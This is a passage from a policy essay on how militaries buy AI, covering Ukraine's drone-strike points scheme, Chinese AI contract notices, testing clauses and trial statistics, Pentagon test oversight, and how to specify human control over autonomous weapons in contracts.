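Ukraine has a much shorter path from the battlefield to an order. Under a scheme its government started in 2024, a drone unit uploads video of each strike, officials check it, and the unit earns points that depend on the target. The unit spends the points on drones and other equipment, including through the Brave1 marketplace, and the state pays the manufacturer. Adams (2025) reported in the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* that units earned 40 points for destroying a tank, 20 for damaging one and up to 50 for a mobile rocket launcher.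 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, told the Guardian later that year that the government had doubled the points for killing a soldier from 6 to 12.

The government can steer thousands of attacks by changing the point values. Suppose a tank is worth 40 points and a soldier 6, and a unit has 20 drones. If one flight in ten succeeds against tanks and one in four against soldiers (these rates are invented), attacking tanks earns 80 points and attacking soldiers earns 30, so the unit will look for tanks. Doubling the value of a soldier raises the second figure to 60. If tanks have also become scarce and only one flight in twenty succeeds against them, attacking tanks earns 40 points and the unit will switch to soldiers. It will also buy different drones, since the best drone for attacking a trench differs from the best one for attacking armor.

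This affects manufacturers quickly. If jamming brings down half of a unit's drones, a model with software that keeps it on target after the radio link fails will earn more points per flight, and units will order it without anyone having to write a requirement for terminal guidance. The measure is also hard for suppliers to game because it is based on destroyed targets, such as tanks, rather than marketing claims.

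The scheme rewards only what a camera can record and an official can credit to one unit. A patrol that finds a minefield or a jamming team that prevents an attack earns fewer points than its work deserves, if any. Units in busy sectors with skilled pilots collect more points, buy better drones and collect still more, while a new unit on a quiet front falls behind. This may be efficient for a few months but harmful over years. The scheme also faces a moral objection to assigning point values to human beings. Its defenders answer that the army already had to ration drones somehow.

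Points also cannot pay for a product that does not exist yet. Ukraine still needs grants, investors and ordinary contracts to fund a company that needs two years and $10 million to develop a new navigation system.

The American Gauntlets fall between this approach and a conventional competition. As in Ukraine, operators' scores decide the orders, but the operators fly the drones at Fort Benning and Fort Carson, and the people who will use them do not choose them.

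### What Chinese contract notices reveal

China publishes no comparable budget, but its armed forces post many unclassified purchase notices online. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined more than 66,000 purchase records from April to November 2020 and identified 343 contracts for AI equipment. Roughly a third were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles. The rest covered intelligence and surveillance, maintenance and logistics, electronic warfare, training simulations, command systems and target recognition. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies less than ten years old.

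*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers nearly 3,000 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. About 1,560 organizations won at least one award, and the paper focuses on the 338 that won two or more. State-owned defense groups and their research institutes were the leading individual winners, but about three-quarters of the 338 were companies with no evident state ownership. Two-thirds of those companies had started since 2010.

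Both studies count contracts, so a notice for a small data-labeling job counts as much as one for a fleet of drones. Classified purchases, which probably include the most advanced weapons, do not appear in either study. Researchers also have to decide from a short text whether a purchase involves AI, and suppliers or officers who want to sound modern have reason to use the term. The notices are good evidence of who sells to the Chinese military and fair evidence of what its units ask for, but they are not evidence that the products work.

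With those limits, the pattern resembles the American one, in that many new firms win agreements but established defense groups remain at the top. Two very different political systems have ended up with similar suppliers, which suggests that where AI skills are located matters at least as much as the details of procurement law.

### Did procurement cause any of this?

Procurement may have created these capabilities, or it may have only been the means of buying what the war in Ukraine, military doctrine and commercial progress had already made attractive. In the second case, the Department of Defense would own something similar today under almost any procurement rules.

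The simplest evidence of whether procurement produced a capability is when it was designed. If a product existed before the military asked for it, something else led to its creation, though the military's order may have changed its design and how many were made. What companies do after losing a bid is more informative. If they drop the product, they were probably keeping it going in the hope of a military sale. The best evidence would be a comparison between companies or countries that differ only in how the military buys. Howell and colleagues had such a comparison for open awards, but nobody has one for Maven, the combat aircraft or the drone programs.

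Small attack drones fit the second reading best. A Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing on the two drone programs opened in March with the observation that the war in Ukraine had permanently changed warfare. Russia and Ukraine build millions of these drones a year from cheap Chinese parts, so the department adopted a weapon that others had already shown to work. Its influence is on the parts. American drones have to use parts made outside China, and that rule created a market for them that would otherwise hardly exist.

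The Gauntlets may also have influenced drone quality. In the first, 24 percent of the drones reached 10 kilometers. In the second, about six months later, all 11 models that operators tested at long distance reached 15 kilometers. Companies appear to have built for the test, though some of the improvement may come from selection, since the second figure leaves out drones that flew only the short-range event.

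Maven is a mixed case. Image recognition was advancing quickly in civilian companies before 2017, which is why the department turned to Google. But the department also paid people to label drone footage from Iraq and Syria and connected 179 intelligence sources on classified networks, which no civilian customer would have done. Analysts and commanders were asking for the system long before it had a secure budget line, though, so a formal requirement had little to do with its growth.

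The combat aircraft is the strongest evidence among these cases that procurement caused a capability to be developed. An uncrewed jet that escorts fighters has no civilian market, and Northrop's self-financed entry suggests that the prospect of one large contract attracted private investment. However, Fury was already in development five years before the prototype award. The Air Force's choice determined which design reached production, and probably whether any design did.

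Replicator's failure suggests that outside events are not enough to produce capabilities. The department announced a clear demand in 2023, with high-level support and plenty of press, but gave the program neither steady money nor a permanent office. Two years later it had stalled, even though the war in Ukraine was making drones increasingly attractive.

Parts makers are deciding whether to build American motor and battery factories based partly on expected drone orders, so Congress's decision on the $53.6 billion request may be a sharper test of what drives their investment. If the request fails and the companies still build, the war and the commercial market were probably driving their plans, but if they cancel, it was probably the promise of military orders.

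## Can a contract require adequate testing?

Maven's first contracts had few requirements the government could enforce. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery, said the Department of Defense had funded the program without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities quickly. They then found that they could not hold companies to their weekly deliverables. The agency is now adding metrics and performance requirements for the models before it awards follow-on contracts, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

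A contract can require testing, but if it requires only "appropriate testing", the supplier can run an easy test, report that the software passed and still comply fully.

### The parts of a testing clause

An enforceable clause needs seven parts. For the vehicle-recognition software, the army might write them like this:

| Part | Possible wording |
| --- | --- |
| Measure | The share of vehicles missed, counting each vehicle once, and the number of false alarms per hour |
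| Threshold and confidence | Tests must show with 95 percent confidence that the software misses fewer than 10 percent of vehicles |
| Test data | Footage that the army chooses from the places and seasons in which it expects to operate, and that the company has never seen |
| Independent tester | An army test center gets a working copy and the documentation, and can run the software without the company's staff |
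| Retesting | Every new version takes the test again before analysts use it |
| Logs | The software records each alert, the video frame, the analyst's response and the version number |
| Consequence | If a version fails, analysts keep the old one and the army withholds payment; after two failures it can end the contract |

Each of these parts is much less effective without the others. A strict threshold does little if the company picks the test video. Logs are also incomplete, because software that overlooks a truck raises no alert and so leaves no record. To catch these misses, the army would also have to store a random sample of the video in which the software found nothing and pay someone to watch it.

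The White House budget office covered part of this list in its April 2025 guidance on buying AI. Under the guidance, agencies that run independent evaluations should use data that the vendor cannot access and that closely resembles the data the system will handle in use. The guidance exempts national security systems, which would include most targeting software, but the reasoning applies equally to them.

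### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the army wants to be 95 percent confident that a system makes errors in less than 1 percent of cases. A system with an error rate of exactly 1 percent would just miss this standard, but it could still pass a short test by luck. Its chance of getting one case right is 0.99, its chance of getting two right is 0.99 × 0.99, and so on. Its chance of a perfect record falls below 5 percent at the 299th trial, so a system that completes 299 independent trials without an error has met the standard. A system that makes one error needs 473 trials in total, because an unreliable system is more likely to make at most one error than to make none.

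| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Each tenfold reduction in the error rate takes about ten times as many trials.

The shortest test, 299 trials without an error, often fails good products. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would pass only 22 percent of the time. Even a system with an error rate of 0.1 percent would fail about one time in four. If the contract instead allows one error in 473 trials, the system with the 0.1 percent rate would pass 92 percent of the time, so a company that trusts its product should prefer the longer test.

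The contract also has to limit how many times a company can take the test. A system that falls just short of the required reliability passes the 299-trial test 5 percent of the time. With ten attempts on fresh data, its chance of passing at least once is about 40 percent.

The same reasoning applies to the army's earlier test, in which the software had to find at least 90 percent of 500 vehicles. A model that found exactly 450 met that requirement, but its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 87.5 percent. For the test to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is above 90 percent, the model could miss at most 38 vehicles.

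Even that is too generous, because the test counted 500 video frames that showed a vehicle. If each truck appears in 20 frames, the test included only 25 trucks. Software that recognizes a truck in one frame will usually recognize it in the next, so the army has closer to 25 independent trials than 500. A perfect score on 25 trucks would show only that the software misses fewer than about 11 percent. The clause therefore has to define what counts as a trial.

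Replaying recorded video is cheap, but live trials of a weapon are expensive. At a hypothetical $5,000 a flight, 2,995 flights would cost about $15 million. Simulation can replace some live trials. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that the Army's test command has built digital models of its vehicle ranges and can run far more repetitions in simulation than on the ground, including in weather that doesn't occur on the day of the test. But an inaccurate simulation gives misleading results, so a contract that accepts simulated trials should also require enough live ones to check whether the two agree.

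### Updates, new terrain and demonstrations

A test result holds only for the software version and conditions tested. Suppose the software makes errors in 0.5 percent of cases on plains and 6 percent in forest. If 95 percent of the test cases come from plains, the average error rate is under 0.8 percent, within a 1 percent limit. When a brigade using the software moves to an area that is half forest, the rate rises to 3.25 percent, although nobody has changed the software.

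The army can protect itself by setting a limit for each condition, but each condition then needs its own trials. Three kinds of terrain, in summer and winter, by day and by night, make twelve combinations, which would take 3,588 trials at 299 each. Most buyers will test only the few conditions that matter most and restrict the software to those, and the contract should include that restriction.

An update raises a similar problem. Retraining on forest video may correct errors in forest but introduce new ones on plains, and engineers cannot find the new errors by reading the code. The army can save work by running the old and new versions on the same stored video and checking the clips where they disagree. But a company that learns which clips its software failed can train on them, and those clips are then no longer a fair test. Four updates a year, with 299 new trials each, would use up nearly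 1,200 labelled clips for a single condition. The labelling would probably cost more than the computing.

Demonstrations are a weaker substitute. They usually involve few trials, and the seller often has a say in the conditions. Even a large, fair event gives limited evidence of reliability. In the second Drone Dominance Gauntlet, each drone model made about 81 flights on average. A model that completed 81 flights without a failure would have shown only that it fails less than 3.6 percent of the time. That may be enough to rank drones and decide which to order, but it would be poor evidence for software that must almost never pick the wrong target.

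### What GAO found in 13 purchases

The best public evidence on whether US agencies write such terms comes from GAO's April 2026 review of 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. Four of the acquisitions were military. The others belonged to the Department of Homeland Security (four), the Department of Veterans Affairs (three) and the General Services Administration (two), which does much of the government's shared buying. GAO chose the cases for variety, so they can't show how common a problem is.

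GAO also interviewed officials at the Commerce Department, and it reported six problem areas that all five agencies shared:

- access to technical experts
- protection of government data and intellectual property rights
- contracting procedures and time frames that are too slow for AI
- definition of requirements and contract terms
- early testing and continuous evaluation
- pricing and overall cost

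Officials had trouble choosing testing methods both before and after they awarded a contract. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet because the systems vary so much.

An agency without data scientists will struggle to set a test threshold, and one without rights to its own data may be unable to give an outside evaluator a test set. Officials on a Veterans Affairs project to help process benefit claims said limited expertise had made it hard for them even to decide how to compare bidders.

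The military has made some progress. Besides adding performance requirements, Maven officials awarded small contracts to several companies and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. The Army's Project Linchpin, which is building shared AI infrastructure, bought testing as a service under a separate contract. This arrangement has clear advantages because the developer does not employ the tester and several programs can share the tester's equipment and skills. It doesn't solve the access problem, because the tester still needs the developer to hand over its model. Linchpin is evidence that the Army can buy testing separately, but GAO does not report how rigorous the tests were.

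Linchpin officials also said buyers often underestimate the cost of AI because they budget for training a model and forget about supporting it afterwards. Retesting is one of those support costs. Fees can be large even without retesting. For the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle, companies offered targeting software at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army rejected the offer.

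The clearest failure to secure testing was at a civilian agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. Officials could not award a new contract in time to meet their deadlines, so they used an existing one, which limited the AI terms they could add. As a result, they could not require post-award testing to improve the software's planning features. A military office that orders AI through an existing contract to save time could face the same problem, though GAO did not report a military case.

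A second FEMA project assessed storm and flood damage from aerial images. Staff noticed that the model had trouble telling types of dwellings apart and expected it to be less accurate in regions its training images did not cover. They told the company but kept no record, and the agency later extended the work for 12 months. Another FEMA office using the same contract could easily have relied on the model without knowing its weaknesses. FEMA had retired both tools by February 2026.

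The review's main finding was that agencies were losing the lessons they learned. Under the 2025 guidance, agencies were supposed to share these lessons, including useful contract language, through an online repository. None of the four agencies with cases in the review had a policy requiring staff to record them, and officials at all four said they did not do so systematically. Veterans Affairs had dropped a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicide risk because it added too little to existing tools for its cost. Staff recorded no lessons, although the department had several similar purchases under way. All four agencies agreed to change their policies. Until the Pentagon changes its own, the next program office may have to rediscover what Maven's staff learned about enforceable requirements.

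### Where testing terms can enter

Goussac and Boulanin argue that a military has two especially good chances to secure such terms. When officials write the specification, they can turn principles such as reliability into numbers that testers can check, which are hard to add later. When they negotiate the contract, they can settle what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. They can also require the supplier to provide the documents military lawyers need for legal review.

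Many countries must conduct such reviews under Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. If a weapon's software changes every few months, it is unclear when an updated system counts as new. Goussac and Boulanin suggest using the contract to plan for repeated reviews as the software develops, much as the retesting part of the clause provides for repeated checks of accuracy.

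They want governments to specify confidence thresholds and documentation requirements in advance, as well as error rates and test protocols. A company that learns late that the army wants 2,995 trials instead of 299 may have to rebuild its product and will have to revise its price.

They also insist that a state needs its own experts or trusted evaluators to check suppliers' claims independently. Britain has begun to build this capacity. In November 2025 its Defence AI Centre launched a pilot with the British company Advai called the AI Model Arena, which scores models against the defence ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. This should help officials compare products before they buy, but a shared benchmark cannot show how a model will perform with a particular brigade's cameras and terrain. Ukraine reportedly puts products through a legal and ethical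 review before they can receive money or be sold through Brave1, but it has published few details about the review.

Even a well-equipped tester can learn only some of how a system will behave. For some conventional software, engineers can prove mathematically that the program will always stay within set limits. Such proofs are difficult for systems that learn from data, so testers rely on simulations and trials. When a model fails, they often can't tell why, which makes it harder to predict where it will fail next. The statistics above also don't cover conditions that nobody thought to test.

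Goussac and Boulanin base their argument on policy documents, interviews and a workshop, and they say it is hard to establish how states carry out their commitments in faster procurement. They don't show that any military has written a complete clause of this kind. The United States came close to having a template in 2022, when the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and remedies. The Department of War's January 2026 strategy memo required the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. The only standard contract language the memo orders is the "any lawful use" term.

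### Testers with less authority

The Pentagon has an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, that oversees testing under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to eliminate any functions that were redundant or not required by law and to cut its civilian staff. The office must still by law approve operational test plans for major weapons programs, but its other work is more vulnerable to cuts. In 2023 the office said that testing AI-enabled systems would need updated guidance, which may now take longer to arrive. Many AI purchases are also too small to count as major programs, so the legal requirement often doesn't cover them.

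Another Hegseth memo, in November 2025, directed the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements, while also modernizing test facilities.

In December 2025, GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test repeatedly, use detailed digital models of the product and collect user feedback throughout. The policies reflected some of these practices for the software pathway and for urgent needs. They largely did not for major programs and the middle tier of acquisition, which account for most weapons spending.

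Involving testers late matters most for contracts. Army test officials said they were not always involved early enough to get requirements for test data into the contract. Air Force testers depend on acquisition officials to obtain a contractor's models and data, which in some instances took an extra year of negotiation. Officials from nearly half of the eight programs GAO examined said they had not asked testers for input on the acquisition strategy. Navy testers said that many programs prefer to delay testing while they fix technical problems, and that the current rules give managers no incentive to involve testers earlier.

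GAO studied aircraft, ships and other weapons, so its findings don't apply directly to a recognition model. But negotiations with an AI company would probably also take a year, since it has at least as much reason as an aircraft maker to guard its models and data.

The department agreed with seven of the auditors' 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five, and rejected one, which asked the Navy to require formal agreements with users about feedback during testing. It called having testers help shape acquisition strategies sound practice, but said test policy could not require this until acquisition policy changed. The department agreed to make that change.

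The January 2026 strategy memo added a way to avoid testing rules. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate, and it creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that no law imposes. Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that the memo doesn't mention compensating controls for those waivers. She also questioned how a department that spent years building lifecycle tests could fit them into the 30 days the memo allows for deploying a new model.

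The board cannot waive a test that Congress has ordered. A testing clause in a contract falls between such a law and Pentagon policy. It binds the supplier, and a waiver of the policy does not by itself erase it, but the buyer can choose not to enforce it. A clause can therefore protect the army much better from a careless company than from its own impatient leaders.

The Department of Homeland Security's written policy goes further. The department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026).

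### The case that delay is the greater risk

Defense officials have a serious argument for this approach. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the Barrier Removal Board, as saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era." Air University reports that Hegseth said barriers in testing and contracting now count as "operational risks". An army that waits for a perfect system has to fight without it, and nobody audits the losses that result. The war in Ukraine supports the argument, since an advantage from AI there can vanish within months as the enemy adapts.

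Suppose a hundred enemy vehicles pass through the brigade's area each month. Overloaded analysts spot 40 of them, and with the software they would spot 80. Each month of delay then leaves 40 more vehicles unspotted, or 240 over a six-month test. A few more points of accuracy are worth little by comparison.

But the figure of 80 is only the company's estimate until somebody tests it. If the software finds 30 vehicles and the analysts trust it enough to stop watching the video, the army is worse off than before and doesn't know it. The strategy's plan to collect feedback from users within days would catch false alarms, which annoy people, but probably not missed vehicles, because nobody sees them. And where an alert can lead to a strike, some of the harm from an error falls on people who had no part in the decision to hurry.

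Much of the delay also comes from causes other than the trials. Running the vehicle software on 299 recorded clips would take hours. Collecting and labelling the clips might take a few weeks, and negotiating for access to the model could take the year that Air Force testers described. An army that settles access and test data when it signs the contract can test quickly later. This works less well for missiles or drones that need thousands of live trials, because officials then have to choose between speed and confidence.

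Pentagon programs often cite problems found in testing as a reason for delays, but GAO thinks tests mostly reveal problems that unrealistic plans had already caused. The Pentagon and the Navy objected that GAO's report unfairly blamed testing for delays, and GAO clarified that a combination of factors was responsible. If GAO is right, skipping a test doesn't make the product ready any sooner, and its problems are found in the field instead of on the test range.

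### What Congress has enacted

The main recent provisions are in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) analyzes them. Section 1533 orders the Pentagon to set up a team under its AI chief and to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models the Pentagon is considering buying.

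The framework is not due until June 2027, and the assessments of major systems not until January 2028. Under the 30-day rule, the department could replace its main chatbot models several times before anyone has to assess one. Congress also left the department to set all the substantive requirements, including how accurate a model must be. Basumallik and colleagues think this is partly sensible, because numbers in a statute would soon be out of date, but they criticize vague terms such as "governance structures".

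A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, unless it is used only for research or testing. GenAI.mil easily qualifies, but a targeting tool that forty officers use does not, although its errors could do far more harm. The act is unclear about how far the framework applies to systems with fewer users.

Section 1513 comes closest to a mandatory contract clause. It requires the department to develop security standards for AI and to apply them to contractors by changing its procurement rules or by similar action. The standards cover threats such as insiders and tampering with training data, but not accuracy. The department must also weigh their security benefits against how much they would slow AI development. Other sections create a task force for isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI, and a senior committee to write a policy on evaluating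 and adopting advanced AI. By the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that the committee existed, though the law did not require the department to announce it.

Section 1061 requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, which includes testing requirements, and to explain why. The January strategy sets no similar reporting requirement for the Barrier Removal Board.

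The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists a digital test environment and a pilot program for using commercial software in testing. Both could speed up testing without weakening it. But before the 2026 act became law, Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that it would roll back testing requirements and the disclosures that help officials judge a fair price.

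Basumallik and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the House and Senate committee drafts for fiscal 2027 included provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. Contract writers now mostly lack a record of how fielded systems fail. Such reports could provide one, which they could use to choose the conditions for the next test.

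## Can human control be written into a specification?

Testers can measure how often software mistakes a tractor for a tank, but testing can't determine who decides to fire. The main US rule on who decides is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive bans no weapon. Breaking Defense reported at the time that Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision to reporters, said so himself.

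The strictest rules apply to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, along with the research chief in the first and the acquisition chief in the second.

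Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised defenses that protect a base, a crewed ship or vehicle, or a deployed uncrewed craft against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects, not people. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects are also exempt. A program must document why an exemption applies, whichever acquisition pathway it uses.

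The timing of official approval suits programs that start on paper. A company that arrives with a finished autonomous drone, built with its own money, made its main design choices before any official could approve them.

The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. That arguably leaves out software that only proposes targets, such as the vehicle-recognition program in the earlier example or much of Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

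### The rule in late 2026

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need. Congress has gradually increased its oversight of that power, as Basumallik and colleagues describe. The department must brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive and report annually through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The fiscal 2026 act requires unclassified waiver notices that describe the weapon and give the waiver's expected duration. It does not require another notice if officials extend the waiver beyond that.

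President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on June 5, 2026, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline passed on September 3, and the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rule.

Trump's order defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. A weapon could meet that definition if staff noticed a bad strike and fixed the software afterwards. The order also requires agencies to use contract clauses or other means to prevent companies from disabling AI systems that troops depend on. The military must therefore control any abort feature in a US contract, which limits how far suppliers such as Anthropic and OpenAI can enforce their own terms on autonomous weapons.

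A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter that a rapid rewrite could weaken safeguards against friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He also worried that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that an ally would restrict American use of its bases.

Congress may put much of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it fails. The weapon would also have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that the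 weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House committee's draft would give the department a year to update its policy and require the policy to include procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending an attack. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists only the House bill, which suggests the two chambers have not yet agreed on a final text.

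### Why a contract cannot just repeat the phrase

Suppose the army copies "appropriate levels of human judgment" into a contract. One company delivers software that shows an analyst each proposed target and waits for approval. Another delivers a drone that an officer launches toward a valley, where it hunts for vehicles by itself for half an hour. Both can claim to have complied. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues cite, explains that the phrase does not require manual control. It can be enough for a person to assess the area and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own.

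Vague wording about human control is useful in a policy that has to cover many kinds of weapons. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while an officer who wants to attack a parked truck may have an hour. In a contract, though, the same wording leaves a tester with nothing to measure and a contracting officer with no grounds for withholding payment.

The phrase also describes something a supplier cannot deliver, because the people who exercise judgment are the army's commanders and operators. The supplier can build a product that gives them enough time and information and a way to stop an attack, but the army has to provide enough trained people. A useful human-control requirement therefore has to set obligations for both the supplier and the army.

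The directive instructs the department's research chief and its AI office to develop "concrete, testable requirements" for the department's ethical principles on AI. Some of the directive's own rules are already close to testable. A weapon has to complete an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it has to break off or get more input from an operator. Its controls have to make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

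For the vehicle-recognition software, now connected to armed drones, the army might write the requirement like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of control | Possible wording | How testers could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to review | Each proposed target stays on screen for at least 10 seconds before anyone can approve it, and no operator gets more than six a minute | Run the system at the busiest expected rate and time each decision |
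| Information shown | The screen shows the surroundings as well as the vehicle, and the age of the image | Plant errors, such as a bus full of civilians beside the truck, and count how many operators notice |
| Working abort | An operator can cancel an attack until five seconds before impact | Cancel attacks at random moments, with and without jamming |
| Area and duration | The drone attacks only inside a box and a time window that the commander sets | Place targets just outside the box, and let the window expire in flight |
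| Logs | The system records each proposal, what the operator saw, how long the decision took and who made it | Reconstruct a sample of attacks from the logs alone |
| Operator training | The company supplies a simulator, and the army lets nobody operate the system before passing a course on it | Retest operators every six months |

The limits on area and duration depend on each other. A drone that flies at 100 kilometers an hour for 30 minutes can reach any point within 50 kilometers, an area of about 7,850 square kilometers. If the commander allows it only two minutes, the area shrinks to about 35 square kilometers. An officer can know a good deal about the vehicles, farms and roads in the smaller area, but very little about those in the larger one.

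The Senate committee's draft covers most of the features in the table but apparently gives no numbers for them. A program office would still have to choose the numbers, and that choice can matter more than the list of features.

### Twenty targets a minute

Suppose the software proposes 20 targets a minute in heavy fighting, and an operator needs ten seconds to examine each one. That makes 200 seconds of work every minute, so the army needs four operators.

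Suppose the contract pays for one operator station. The operator can spend three seconds on each of 20 targets, or examine six properly and approve the other 14 unseen. The operator could also let those 14 go, but a commander under pressure to hit targets is unlikely to accept that for long. Nobody wrote that the army should skip the review, and the specification may even promise a human decision on every target, but the officials who paid for only one station decided against proper review in practice.

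Four operators are the bare minimum, because targets don't arrive at even intervals. In a standard queueing model, with random arrivals and review times that vary widely around ten seconds, a proposal waits an average of about ten seconds for one of the four to be free. With a fifth operator, the average wait falls to about two seconds. Staffing four stations day and night takes 672 hours of work a week, or 16 people working 42 hours each, not counting leave.

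The time allowed per target has the largest effect on cost. In the earlier strike chain, the analyst's check took 60 seconds, so checking 20 targets a minute would take 20 operators. A company that offers the same output with one operator will probably describe this as efficient, but that operator would have only three seconds per target.

The army could instead reduce the number of proposals. If the software ranks possible targets and shows only the top six each minute, one operator can keep up, but the army gives up some real targets. This may well be the right choice, especially if many of the lower-ranked proposals are false alarms. Officials can see the trade-off only if the specification covers the proposal rate, the review time and the number of stations together.

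The army should also test whether ten seconds is enough. It can show operators the same proposals for five, ten, 20 and 40 seconds and find the point at which extra time no longer helps them catch errors.

### Design comes before the legal review

The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues that by the time lawyers review a weapon under Article 36, engineers have already chosen the software architecture, the training data and the means of human oversight, which are hard and expensive to change. Its author, Anke Allenhöfer, is a reserve lieutenant colonel in the German armed forces and lead counsel at a defense technology company. The law of war obliges attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it doesn't prescribe how a screen or a model should work, so engineers decide that themselves. A government can influence those decisions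 by stating its requirements before it awards the contract.

She advises dividing the requirements into two groups. Compliance with the law of war should be mandatory, with officials breaking it down into checkable criteria and excluding any product that fails. Qualities such as explainability, robustness and ease of auditing should earn points. She expects companies to invest in these qualities only if buyers consistently reward them. She thinks that if several large buyers used similar criteria, companies would probably follow them for all their customers.

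How much a scoring criterion influences companies depends on its weight. Suppose two firms offer targeting software, and the army scores price, accuracy and ease of auditing. Firm A gets 95, 90 and 20 percent of the available points, and Firm B gets 75, 80 and 90 percent.

| Weights for price, accuracy and auditing | Firm A | Firm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40, 40, 20 | 78 | 80 |
| 45, 45, 10 | 85 | 79 |

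The auditable product wins with a weight of 20 but loses with a weight of 10, and the next firm to enter the market will notice. Features that people need to control a weapon, such as the abort, therefore belong in the mandatory group, where a low price cannot make up for their absence.

Allenhöfer makes a persuasive argument about incentives but gives no example of a purchase in which such criteria changed a design. Her employer's industry would also benefit if governments paid more for compliance. But her point about timing doesn't depend on such an example, since it is widely accepted that changing a finished system costs more than changing a plan.

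The Article 36 review still matters, because a weapon can meet its specification and still be unlawful in some uses. The two processes work best if the reviewing lawyers join before the call for offers. If they conclude that the strike software would be lawful only if an operator can check for civilians near each target, officials can require a wide view of the scene. If the lawyers see the system only after delivery, they may find that the screen shows only a close-up of the vehicle. The army would then have to pay for a change, restrict the system's use or accept a weak review.

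Procurement also gives the lawyers who review weapons access to information. Article 36 requires states to review their weapons, but the manufacturer holds most of the information and has no duty under the article. Allenhöfer recommends that contracts plan for repeated reviews and require manufacturers to accept and carry out requested changes.

The contract then has to define which updates trigger a new review. Directive 3000.09 already lists such triggers for its own senior approvals. A modified autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed enough to put it outside the earlier approval. An army could copy that list into a contract and add more specific thresholds, for example that any new class of target counts as a substantial change. The United States has not joined the treaty that contains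 Article 36, but the Defense Department runs its own legal reviews, and its general counsel takes part in the directive's approval process.

### A funding ban and a chain of named officials

The European Union pays for joint defense research and development through the European Defence Fund. The 2021 regulation that set up the fund bars it from supporting lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in strikes against humans, but still allows funding for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

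Applicants fill out an ethics self-assessment. The European Commission screens the proposals with help from independent experts and sends those with serious or complex issues to a fuller assessment. It can reject a project on ethical grounds.

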